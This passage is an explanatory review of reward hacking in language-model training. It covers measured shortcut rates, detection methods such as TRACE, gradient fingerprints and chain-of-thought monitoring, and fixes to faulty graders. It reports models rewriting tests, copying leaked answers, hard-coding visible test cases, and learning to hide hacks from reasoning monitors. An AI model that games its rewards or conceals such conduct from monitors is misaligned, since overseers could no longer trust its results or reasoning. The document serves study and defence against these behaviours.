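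| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0% to 14% |

On the hardest puzzles, a verifier that checked only the labels would accept about 77% of GPT-5-nano's answers, although only 3% contain a genuine rule.

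None of the eight models without RLVR took the shortcut. This fits the view that RLVR causes it, but three of the eight settings with RLVR had no shortcuts either. Helff and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The two groups differ in other ways too. GPT-4o wrote about 0.3 million tokens on the whole benchmark, compared with 13.1 million for GPT-5-mini at high effort. Between 39% and 53% of the answers from the three Ministral models were not valid logic programs. The two larger OLMo models make a closer comparison. OLMo-3.1 was trained with RLVR for longer under the same set-up, and it took 13 shortcuts, while the other model took none.

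More reasoning led to more shortcuts. According to the paper's text, GPT-5-mini took 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (the detailed counts add up to 83). But it also solved more puzzles properly, rising from about 548 to 678 to 795, so the extra reasoning produced more new solutions than new shortcuts.

Together, the models produced 40 shortcuts in 8,000 answers on the ten easier levels (0.5%) and 458 in 8,000 on the ten harder levels (5.7%). In the eight settings with RLVR, the rates were about 1% and 11%. GPT-5-nano produced nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts. Without it, the counts are 4 and 128, so shortcuts still become more common with difficulty, although the overall rate depends largely on this one model.

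### Two training runs that differed only in the verifier

To test whether the verifier can cause the shortcut, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy for sorting the original trains correctly and the other for sorting the renamed ones correctly.

In the first run, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The score on the original puzzles then kept rising while the score on the renamed puzzles levelled off. By the end, they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

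Only the verifier differed between the runs, so this is much better evidence of cause than the comparison between companies' models. It doesn't show how GPT-5-nano came to take shortcuts, because OpenAI has not said which verifiers it used. The paper reports only one run with each verifier, using one small model. All its results come from one type of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether they extend to mathematics or other kinds of reasoning.

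### Right answers on science benchmarks

Shortcuts are harder to define in mathematics and science. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used three criteria to audit 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test of expert knowledge.

1. The shortcut replaces an essential step that the problem is meant to test.
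2. It avoids the skill in question, and is not just a different legitimate method.
3. The reasoning doesn't establish the answer, but only shows that it fits some of the conditions.

One chemistry question asked for a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it is 81% metal, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for the obvious alternatives, thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%). Trying candidates would have been legitimate if the model had used the data to rule out the others.

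Another of their examples fits the criteria less well. The problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because the model searched for the answer instead of using the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves the answer is correct, and the third criterion doesn't seem to apply.

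| Model | Right answers | Shortcuts among all solutions | Shortcuts among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% |
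| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% |

The share among all solutions includes shortcuts that led to wrong answers, although the paper's formal definition requires a right answer. The share among right answers better indicates how much a benchmark score overstates a model's reasoning. For seven of the eleven models, that share is between 17% and 24%.

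Ren and colleagues write that this share grows steeply as models get weaker. This fits the two ends of the table better than the middle. GPT-5.2 got fewer than half as many answers right as GPT-5.5, but a slightly lower share of its right answers were shortcuts. GPT-4.1's 44.1% is based on fewer than 40 right answers.

Difficulty had a clearer effect. The audit flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to HLE questions. The type of answer may also matter, since the rate was 42% on HLE mathematics but only 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have established, that whole numbers are easier to guess and check than formulas.

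### How reliable the audit is

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 audited each solution without seeing the reference answer and decided by majority vote whether to flag it. No model audited its own work, so when one of these three had written the solution, the other two both had to agree to flag it. This makes a flag less likely and may partly explain why Gemini has the lowest rate in the table.

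To check the panel, scientists with doctorates in the relevant field labelled 300 solutions, one expert to each. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, which is modest because calling every solution sound would have produced about 65% agreement. The panel caught 61.2% of the shortcuts the experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered sound.

Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it falsely reported. With these error rates, though, missed shortcuts outnumber false flags only when more than about 30% of solutions are shortcuts. The panel flagged a smaller share than that for seven of the eleven models, so the rates for those models may not be lower bounds.

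However, the 300 solutions were chosen to include many that an earlier version of the audit had flagged, so the panel's errors on them may not be typical. When Ren and colleagues corrected the earlier version's estimates for this sampling, the estimates for three models rose from 31% to 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. This supports the claim of undercounting for those models as a group, but individual figures in the table could still be too high.

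The audit can't show where the shortcuts come from. Ren and colleagues point out that when a grader compares only final answers, a model that guesses an answer and checks it gets more reward than one that gives up. But they call the link to reinforcement learning a conjecture, and they trained no models to test it.

Their comparison of successive versions does not clearly support it. With one outside judge for each family, the rate among all solutions fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. In the main audit, most of that increase came from wrong answers, since the rate among right answers rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

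### Faulty tests in an existing benchmark

Graders can reward wrong answers even when nobody has planted a loophole. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether training makes such answers more common, and registered the main predictions before collecting the data.

The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps of GRPO. Five runs used the original tests as the grader and five used the extra ones, with everything else the same. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones counted as a false positive.

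The share of false positives among programs that passed the original tests hardly changed during training. It was 15.3% before training, 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The difference between the two quarters could easily be chance. On 292 problems outside the training set, the policies trained with the original tests ended up 0.20 percentage points behind the other policies, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. The registered limit for a harmless difference was 1.5 points.

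Some false positives are correct programs, because the extra tests contain mistakes. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and found that 47.6% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. So about 7% of the programs that earned a reward were wrong. This part of the study was exploratory, and the 47.6% figure started at 68.8% and fell as successive revisions of the rules excluded more faulty tests.

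The models appear to have produced these wrong programs before training. For 11 problems that kept producing false positives, Zhang compared the false positives from training with those in fresh samples from the untrained models. On nine of the 11, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among those from training.

This stability is surprising because some updates reinforced only errors. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive. Zhang repeated the experiment with small DeepSeek and Llama models and again found no growth, even in runs of 800 steps. The longer DeepSeek result is fairly firm, but the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points. None of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models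 or longer programs.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports a largely negative result. The gap between the scores from an insecure verifier and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward. No training run within the researchers' budget produced a high rate of hacking. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that the weak tests missed, so counting every disagreement between two verifiers as a hack would overstate the rate.

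### Shortcuts learned from a few bad examples

A policy may pick up a shortcut before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with a number game. In one puzzle, the policy must make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each number once. It can rewrite both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. Changing the test or the puzzle is tampering, but the researchers measured unusually clearly how a shortcut spreads.

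When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for example, calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target from 57 to 175. In the final evaluation, it cheated on 60.7% of the puzzles.

The researchers then added a first stage of supervised fine-tuning. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. The filter had the same weakness as the grader, so it let through cases where o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle and rewrote the test instead. These cases made up 1.2% of the examples they kept, or fewer than 200.

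After learning from these examples, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate to 96.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat without the examples. When Khalifa and colleagues repeated the training without the bad examples, cheating stayed near zero, so the increase depended on those few examples.

The effect varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated even after seeing the bad examples, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time. A higher share of bad examples could raise these rates. With a fixed set of 2,000 examples, 5% of them bad, Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time.

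The shortcuts also carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, in a form closer to the lists of trains. Asked for a function that adds up squares, one trained model wrote one that returned 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9, which were the two visible tests, and 0 for anything else. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share with such shortcuts rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The share among all solutions, including those that failed, was lower. A language model classified the solutions, with moderate to substantial agreement with people.

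### Shortcuts that work on many problems

Zhang's stable error rate seems to conflict with the steep rises in the other experiments. The results probably differ because some shortcuts, like stock phrases, work on every problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that, in three training set-ups, hacking increased with the number of problems that shared a shortcut, although the size of the training steps affected whether hacking grew or shrank overall. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model, so that learning on one problem could not affect another.

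This fits the earlier results. Rewriting the test works on every Countdown puzzle, and listing the trains works on every train puzzle. But each faulty MBPP test accepts only particular wrong programs for one problem. Zhang found 55 wrong programs for the problem that produced the most, and all of them were different, so reinforcing one does little to make the next more likely.

### A layout bonus without padding

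A model may not take a shortcut even when it would work on every problem. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 reward functions for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with each function alongside checks of the answer and the format. The best-performing function gave 3 points for reasoning of at least three lines, 2 for two lines and 1 for one, regardless of what the lines contained.

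A policy could collect this bonus by padding its reasoning, so Ahmadi and colleagues examined its answers to all 1,319 test problems. The reasoning averaged 6.13 lines, about twice what the bonus required. Correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.47 against 5.51), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the policy was not padding with empty lines, but note that the audit can't rule out subtler hacks.

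The audit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the function ignores empty lines, so padding answers with them would have earned nothing. The bonus also stops growing at three lines, so it has no effect under GRPO if every answer in a group already has three. Comparing these answers with the untrained model's would show more clearly whether the bonus had changed anything.

Another reward function from the same search did produce a shortcut. It was meant to stop the policy from copying the answer into its reasoning, so it deducted a point if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning and added one otherwise. The policy learned to keep the correct number out of its reasoning and then guess. Its accuracy was 5.5%, compared with 43.8% for a policy trained only on the answer and format checks.

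### The rates side by side

These rates have different denominators and count different things, so averaging them would be meaningless, and a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a worse model or grader.

| Study | Task | Grader | What counts as a shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helff and colleagues | Finding a rule for trains | Program that checks the given labels | Answer passes, but fails after renaming | 0% to 37% of each model's answers |
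| Ren and colleagues | Contest and HLE problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry | Comparison with a reference answer | Right answer without a derivation that establishes it | 8.2% to 44.1% of each model's right answers |
| Zhang | Short Python problems | The benchmark's original tests | Program passes these but fails extra tests | About 15% of rewarded programs, half of them truly wrong; no growth in training |
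| EleutherAI | Programming problems | Insecure verifier | Insecure verifier gives a higher score than a secure one | No high rate in any run |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Number puzzles in editable files | Test that the policy can rewrite | Test passes, but the puzzle remains unsolved | Near 0% to 96.3% of answers after training |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | School arithmetic | Answer and format checks plus a bonus for lines | Padding with empty lines | None found |
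| *BAITBENCH* | Machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts | Judges who review the final solution | Judge classes the solution as reward hacking | 57.1% of verdicts |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Software repair | Software tests | Agent retrieves an existing solution | 4.32% of attempts |

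## How can it be detected?

Most of the rates in the previous section came from tests for a shortcut the researchers already knew about. Renaming the trains, for example, exposes answers that merely list them. But developers often don't know which shortcut a policy will find. They can watch statistics for the whole training run, which reveal when answers collapse onto a template, or test individual answers for signs that the written reasoning did not produce them.

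### Warning signs in the training run

The most informative warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of correctness does not. That measure can be accuracy on problems held out of training, or a stronger grader's assessments of a sample of training answers. Huang and colleagues used a stronger grader to catch a policy that had learned to fool its judge with a single symbol.

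Held-out problems help only if they don't share the loophole. Wang, Pham and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose problem numbers revealed the answers. The trained policy scored 67.9% on new problems with the same loophole, but only 5.7% of its answers were right without depending on the problem numbers, compared with 48.4% for a copy trained on clean problems. Sharing a grader causes the same trouble. In the run that Su described, GPT-4o graded both the training answers and the held-out test, so the held-out score also rose sharply.

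Three other signs are easier to check because they don't require knowing the correct answers: the length of the answers, the KL divergence from the starting model, and the share of answers that begin with the same few words. All three would have revealed the collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed, in which nearly every answer became "Thought Process:".

A collapse of this kind is easy to see because it changes so much of the text. If the untrained model writes a certain complete answer once in a million samples and the trained policy always writes it, the KL divergence is ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. Now suppose that the grader wrongly accepts every negative number, and the policy learns to put a minus sign in front of its final answer. If the untrained model would have written the sign 5% of the time, this adds only ln 20 ≈ 3.0 to the divergence, which can easily be hidden by the ordinary effects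 of training.

Experiments confirm that these statistics can miss a hack behind normal-looking reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, compared a policy that had learned to copy leaked answers with an honest policy. Answer length and KL divergence changed similarly in both training runs. Wang, Pham and colleagues compared individual answers on the same kind of problem. On average, hacked answers were slightly longer than honest ones at training step 5 (299 words against 288) and slightly shorter by step 10 (282 against 292).

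### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues released TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) in October 2025. The method is based on the idea that a policy takes a shortcut when the shortcut is easier than solving the problem. Such a policy can often give a rewarded answer long before its written reasoning reaches one, and TRACE measures how early it can do so.

1. Cut the chain of thought of a finished answer at several points.
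2. After each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and open the final answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Score these early answers with the grader from training, loophole included, and average the rewards at each cut. For mathematics, Wang, Joshi and colleagues sampled five answers per cut. For programming, they sampled one program and used the share of tests it passed, or 1 if it exploited a loophole in the grader.
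4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept. The area under the curve (AUC) is the TRACE score.
5. Compare the score with the untrained model's average, and treat a higher score as a sign of hacking.

Like TRACE, Yu and colleagues' measure of causal importance cuts the reasoning short, but it tracks the probability of the model's final answer, whereas TRACE tracks the reward. If a grader accepts every negative number, TRACE counts an early guess of −5 and a final answer of −22 as successes, even though the answers differ.

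Suppose the prime-number problem is number 77 in its collection, so the prompt begins with the right answer. With cuts at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning, the area is

(r₀/2 + r₂₅ + r₅₀ + r₇₅ + r₁₀₀/2) / 4,

where each r is the average reward at that cut. The rewards in the table are invented.

| Answer | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: adds up the eight primes | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.325 |
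| Hack: copies the problem number | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Honest, from a policy that can do the sum in its head | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 |
| Unsound: counts 9, leaves out 2 and 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.175 |

If the untrained model averages 0.4, TRACE correctly passes the honest answer and flags the copied one. It also wrongly flags the policy that can do the sum easily. The unsound answer passes because its running total doesn't reach 77 until the last number, so the policy did depend on its reasoning, including the mistakes. TRACE detects answers that took too little work, so it is a poor test for mistakes that cancel out.

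### Planted loopholes

To test TRACE, Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted four loopholes.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The right answer appears as the problem number | Accepts any negative number |
| Programming | The prompt includes a correct solution, with instructions not to use it, or to admit to cheating | Accepts any program that contains the word "else" |

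They trained small models, mostly from the Qwen family, with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. The TRACE scores followed the same trend in a run with GRPO. For each loophole, they kept training until the policy earned more reward than an honest policy could on the clean version of the task.

Planting a loophole makes it possible to label the answers reliably. If the prompt contained a hint, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the policy's answer became wrong too. If the grader had a fault, they removed it and graded the answer again. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) takes a similar approach to command-line agents. Because human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable, it plants hacks that a program can recognise.

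For comparison, Wang, Joshi and colleagues had another language model read each problem and answer, including the chain of thought, and say whether the answer was genuine or a hack. The reader was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for mathematics and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for programming. They compared the two methods by F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hacks caught / (2 × hacks caught + hacks missed + false alarms).

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on prompts that all contained a hint, then tested it on prompts with and without hints. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0, while the reader levelled off at about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the reader less than 0.1.

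In a second experiment, only part of the training data had a loophole. Either hints appeared in about a quarter of the mathematics problems, all from the olympiad part of the collection, or the faulty grader marked half of the problems. The policy still learned to hack, and TRACE's F1 quickly rose above 0.8, again higher than the reader's.

TRACE's F1 score of 0.6 in programming could be little better than flagging every answer, because F1 depends on how common hacks are. If a share h of the answers are hacks, a detector that flags everything scores 2h/(1 + h), which is 0.6 when 43% of the answers are hacks and 0.67 when half are. The reader's score of less than 0.1 still shows that it missed nearly every hack.

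Wang, Joshi and colleagues also tried to use TRACE to find a loophole that nobody had identified. They divided the answers into two groups by TRACE score and had a language model compare the groups. The model correctly identified the hint in the problem number, which it failed to do when they grouped the answers by the reader's verdicts. But their prompt told the model that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts". So the experiment shows that TRACE separated the answers well enough for a model to recognise a described loophole, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

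### Where TRACE can go wrong

Easy problems get high scores because, as in the worked example, a model that knows the answer straight away may still write a long explanation, most of it after the answer was available. Reinforcement learning can make this more common and raise TRACE scores on every kind of problem. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring the increase on clean problems and adjusting the threshold, but did not test this.

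Multiple-choice questions cause a related problem, because a random guess among four options earns an average reward of 0.25 wherever the reasoning is cut off, even if the final answer comes from sound reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that policies relied less on their reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions or on puzzles about who is lying. They suspect that these policies were guessing from the available answers. A high TRACE score on such a task can therefore come from a guess, a memorised answer or an easy problem, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone.

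TRACE also works only if the model writes a chain of thought that can be truncated. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to exploit the "else" loophole without writing any reasoning, so the researchers had to leave it out of that comparison. TRACE would also miss a policy that outputs only "Thought process:", for the same reason, though counting repeated openings would catch it immediately.

If the untrained model already copies hints, its high average score will raise the threshold, and TRACE will miss later hacks. Developers could instead set the threshold using a small collection of problems they believe have no loopholes.

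The method takes more compute than the run-level statistics but doesn't require access to the model's weights. With five cuts and five samples at each, testing one answer means generating 25 more short ones, and the model has to accept a partly written chain of thought and continue from it. The method doesn't need a reader stronger than the policy, which is an advantage when the policy is one of the strongest models available.

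### Gradient fingerprints

In April 2026, Wang, Pham and colleagues proposed a detection method called Gradient Fingerprint, or GRIFT. It uses the gradient that would make a given answer more likely, meaning the direction in which training on that answer would push the model's weights. They hypothesize that copying an answer and working it out involve different computations, which leave different patterns in the gradient even when the written reasoning looks the same.

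A gradient for the whole model has billions of numbers, so they reduce it in three stages. First, they choose the five layers whose internal representations differ most from those of the layer before. They then attach small sets of extra weights, called LoRA adapters, to those layers and compute the gradient for the adapters alone. For a prompt x and a response y, this is the gradient of

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

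the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the response's tokens. Finally, they multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which shrinks it to 1,024 numbers, and scale the result to length 1. The first two stages only measure the model, and its weights stay as they were.

To classify the answers, a standard algorithm called k-means sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. An expert then reads the 16 answers closest to the centre of each cluster and judges which ones are hacks. In the experiments, GPT-5.3 played the expert and did not know what the loophole was. The cluster with more honest answers among its 16 becomes the honest cluster. Every other answer gets a score based on its distance from the two centres:

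S = e^(−d_hack) / (e^(−d_hack) + e^(−d_honest)),

where d_hack and d_honest are squared distances. If they are 0.4 and 1.1, then S = 0.670/(0.670 + 0.333) ≈ 0.67, so the answer probably belongs with the hacks.

Wang, Pham and colleagues compared this method with TRACE and with a Qwen2.5 reader on three tasks, at several points during training. Two of the tasks used leaked solutions, as in the TRACE experiments. The third used the multiple-choice law school questions, where the shortcut is to guess.

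| Task | Gradient fingerprints, F1 | TRACE, F1 | Reading the reasoning, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school logic questions | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.4 |
| Programming with a leaked solution | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |
| Mathematics with a leaked answer, early in training | 0.67 to 0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |

TRACE scored nearly 1.0 on the same kind of mathematics hint in the paper that introduced it. The difference is probably due to timing. Wang, Joshi and colleagues began their evaluation only after the hacking policy's reward had exceeded the honest policy's, whereas Wang, Pham and colleagues tested earlier checkpoints, when the policy was still learning to use the hint. A method that works that early is more useful because developers can stop a run before the policy comes to rely on the hack.

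The advantage disappears later in training. On the mathematics problems, the F1 score for gradient fingerprints was 0.77 at step 5, 0.76 at step 10 and 0.67 at step 15, then fell to 0.16 at step 20, when 92% of answers were hacks. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it split the large group of hacks instead of separating out the few honest answers. On the law school questions, a third cluster appeared late in training and lowered the scores.

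The gradients seem to contain information that the text lacks. At step 5, clustering the answers by a numerical summary of their text gave an F1 of 0.58, and using the model's internal representations instead gave 0.65. Of the correct answers kept as honest for further training using gradient fingerprints, 88% passed the test with a wrong hint, compared with 71% of those kept using TRACE.

The comparisons give gradient fingerprints two advantages. The method had GPT-5.3's labels for 32 answers at each checkpoint, whereas TRACE and the Qwen reader had none. The law school questions are multiple-choice, a format that TRACE's developers had already identified as a weakness. By step 30, 78% of the answers to those questions were hacks, so a detector that flagged every answer would score 0.88. Some of the method's lead on those questions could therefore come from flagging more answers.

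The method is slow. Wang, Pham and colleagues report an average of 2.82 minutes per answer with the five selected layers, 10.2 minutes with adapters on every layer, and 120 minutes for the full model. Even with five layers, 1,000 answers would take 47 hours if processed one after another. Choosing five layers also raised the detection F1 score on the law school questions from 0.73 to 0.83 at step 5. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. They can still use tests that need only the answers, such as renaming the trains, or rewording an answer and grading it again.

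### What a reader can still find

Reading the chain of thought did very poorly in these comparisons, but both studies mostly used readers from the Qwen2.5 family, which dates from 2024. On the law school questions, GPT-5 read the reasoning to produce the labels that the methods were tested against. The clues must therefore have been in the text, and the Qwen reader's F1 of 0.4 shows how far it fell short of a stronger reader.

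Some hacks are easy to detect by comparing the policy's conclusion with the reasoning before it. In one of Wang, Joshi and colleagues' problems, a horse earns carrots as it moves around a chessboard, and the answer, 0, is leaked as the problem number. The policy calculated that the horse would earn 128 carrots and pay 126, leaving 2, but then concluded that the most it could earn was 0. In another case, where the grader accepted any negative number, the policy derived n = 22 and submitted −22. However, a contradiction alone doesn't show whether the policy was hacking or made a mistake.

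Reading a model's written reasoning is a better way to detect a shortcut when using the shortcut requires some work. Wang, Joshi and colleagues made the hints harder to use, for example by replacing a leaked answer of 12 with 3 × 3 + 3. The policy took longer to learn this shortcut but eventually earned almost as much reward. Qwen2.5-72B could detect the hack because the policy had to work out the hint in writing. It failed to detect the use of plain hints and the negative-number loophole, which required no calculation.

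Larger reader models did better in their tests, but one with 72 billion parameters did little better than one with 14 billion. Hacks by stronger policies were harder to find because those policies wrote more convincing reasoning. Even GPT-5.3 overestimated how many answers were genuine when it labelled clusters for Wang, Pham and colleagues. At one programming checkpoint, it judged all the sampled answers in the honest cluster to be genuine, but only 59% of that cluster passed the test with a wrong hint. The method only needed it to identify the more honest cluster, which it still did correctly.

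Reading the chain of thought also becomes less reliable if training punishes the hacks found there. Wang, Joshi and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that a model monitoring an agent's chain of thought caught more hacks than one that saw only the outcome. When they made the monitoring model's verdict part of the reward, strong training pressure taught the agent to hack without saying so. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect penalizing high TRACE scores to backfire similarly, by teaching the policy to produce the rewarded answer only at the very end of its reasoning. In the prime-number example, a policy that did this perfectly would score 0.125, lower than the honest answer.

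Google measured a similar effect in a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks missing from the reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that kept the reasoning out of view, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the start, which suggests that the direct pressure caused the drop.

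## What reduces the problem, and what does each remedy cost?

Developers can repair a faulty grader before training, change what the reward measures, or correct the policy while it learns. Testing the grader first takes the fewest resources, but it finds only the faults that someone thinks to test for. The other remedies use extra compute or slow learning, and several only delay hacking.

### Testing the grader with bad answers

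Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, borrows fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program many awkward inputs to see where it fails. Ray starts with simple tasks whose answers are known and alters the answers in set ways. A mathematics answer might lose its final-answer marker, contradict itself, or give a number that is only roughly right. A lenient and a strict verifier then grade every altered answer, and any answer that only the lenient one accepts is a possible exploit.

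Ray planted eleven kinds of fault in verifiers for arithmetic, programs and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software). The faulty arithmetic verifier, for example, treated the first number in a response as the final answer. The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray chose both the faults and the answers, so these rates don't estimate how often verifiers in normal use go wrong.

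The original arithmetic verifier accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. When checks were added one at a time, requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, looking for contradictory final answers made no further difference, and comparing numbers more exactly reduced it to zero.

Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source checker, on 100 answers. It accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those 10 all mentioned the right number in a sentence without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the wrong ones, so the drop from 50 accepted answers to 40, which Ray counts among the drawbacks of strictness, removed only wrong answers. However, the stricter checker failed to parse 24 of the 100 answers, compared with 10 for math-verify, so it might reject correct answers in formats that this sample didn't include.

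A basic check of a mathematics grader needs only a few kinds of answer. For the prime-number problem, whose answer is 77, the grader should score them as follows.

| Test answer | Score if only the number matters | Score if the derivation matters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 0 | 0 |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 0 | 0 |
| A proof that a triangle's angles add up to 180°, then a final answer of 77 | 1 | 0 |
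| The right eight primes, then a final answer of "seventy-seven" | 1 | 1 |
| The right eight primes and a total of 77, then a final answer of 75 | 0 | 0 |

A rule-based verifier will always give the triangle answer a 1, so developers who want a 0 need another kind of grader. Developers should also pair each bad answer with many different problems, because some judges accept a phrase on one dataset but almost never on another. A judge with a 1% acceptance rate could still reject 300 bad answers in a row.

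When a test exposes a fault in a judge, developers can retrain the judge on answers it wrongly accepted or, in mathematics, leave the question out of the judge's prompt, but neither remedy closes every loophole.

Prepared test answers can't cover everything a trained policy might write. Ray used simple optimisers that chose among ready-made answers, and didn't train a language model. Zhang tested a check on the policy's own answers by sampling 16 programs per task from the model before training and counting those that passed the benchmark's original tests but failed the larger set. Tasks with more such programs tended to produce more rewarded false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

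This check finds the faults that the policy will meet from the start, but it needs a stricter grader for comparison and doesn't predict how much harm the faults will do. Training with the larger test set removed 8.4 percentage points of inflated reward but hardly improved the policy on new problems.

### How policies exploit rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that policies exploit a rubric's specific criteria, even though such criteria should leave less room for style to affect the score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap grader, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B to check the criteria.

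To measure the gap between the training grader's scores and true quality, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three leading models from different companies grade the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training grader had just started to accept and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
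|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The grader gave false credit in three ways. In 36% of cases, it gave full credit to an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something that the answer implied but didn't state. In the other 29%, it gave credit to an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. GPT-OSS-120B made these kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often as GPT-4o-mini.

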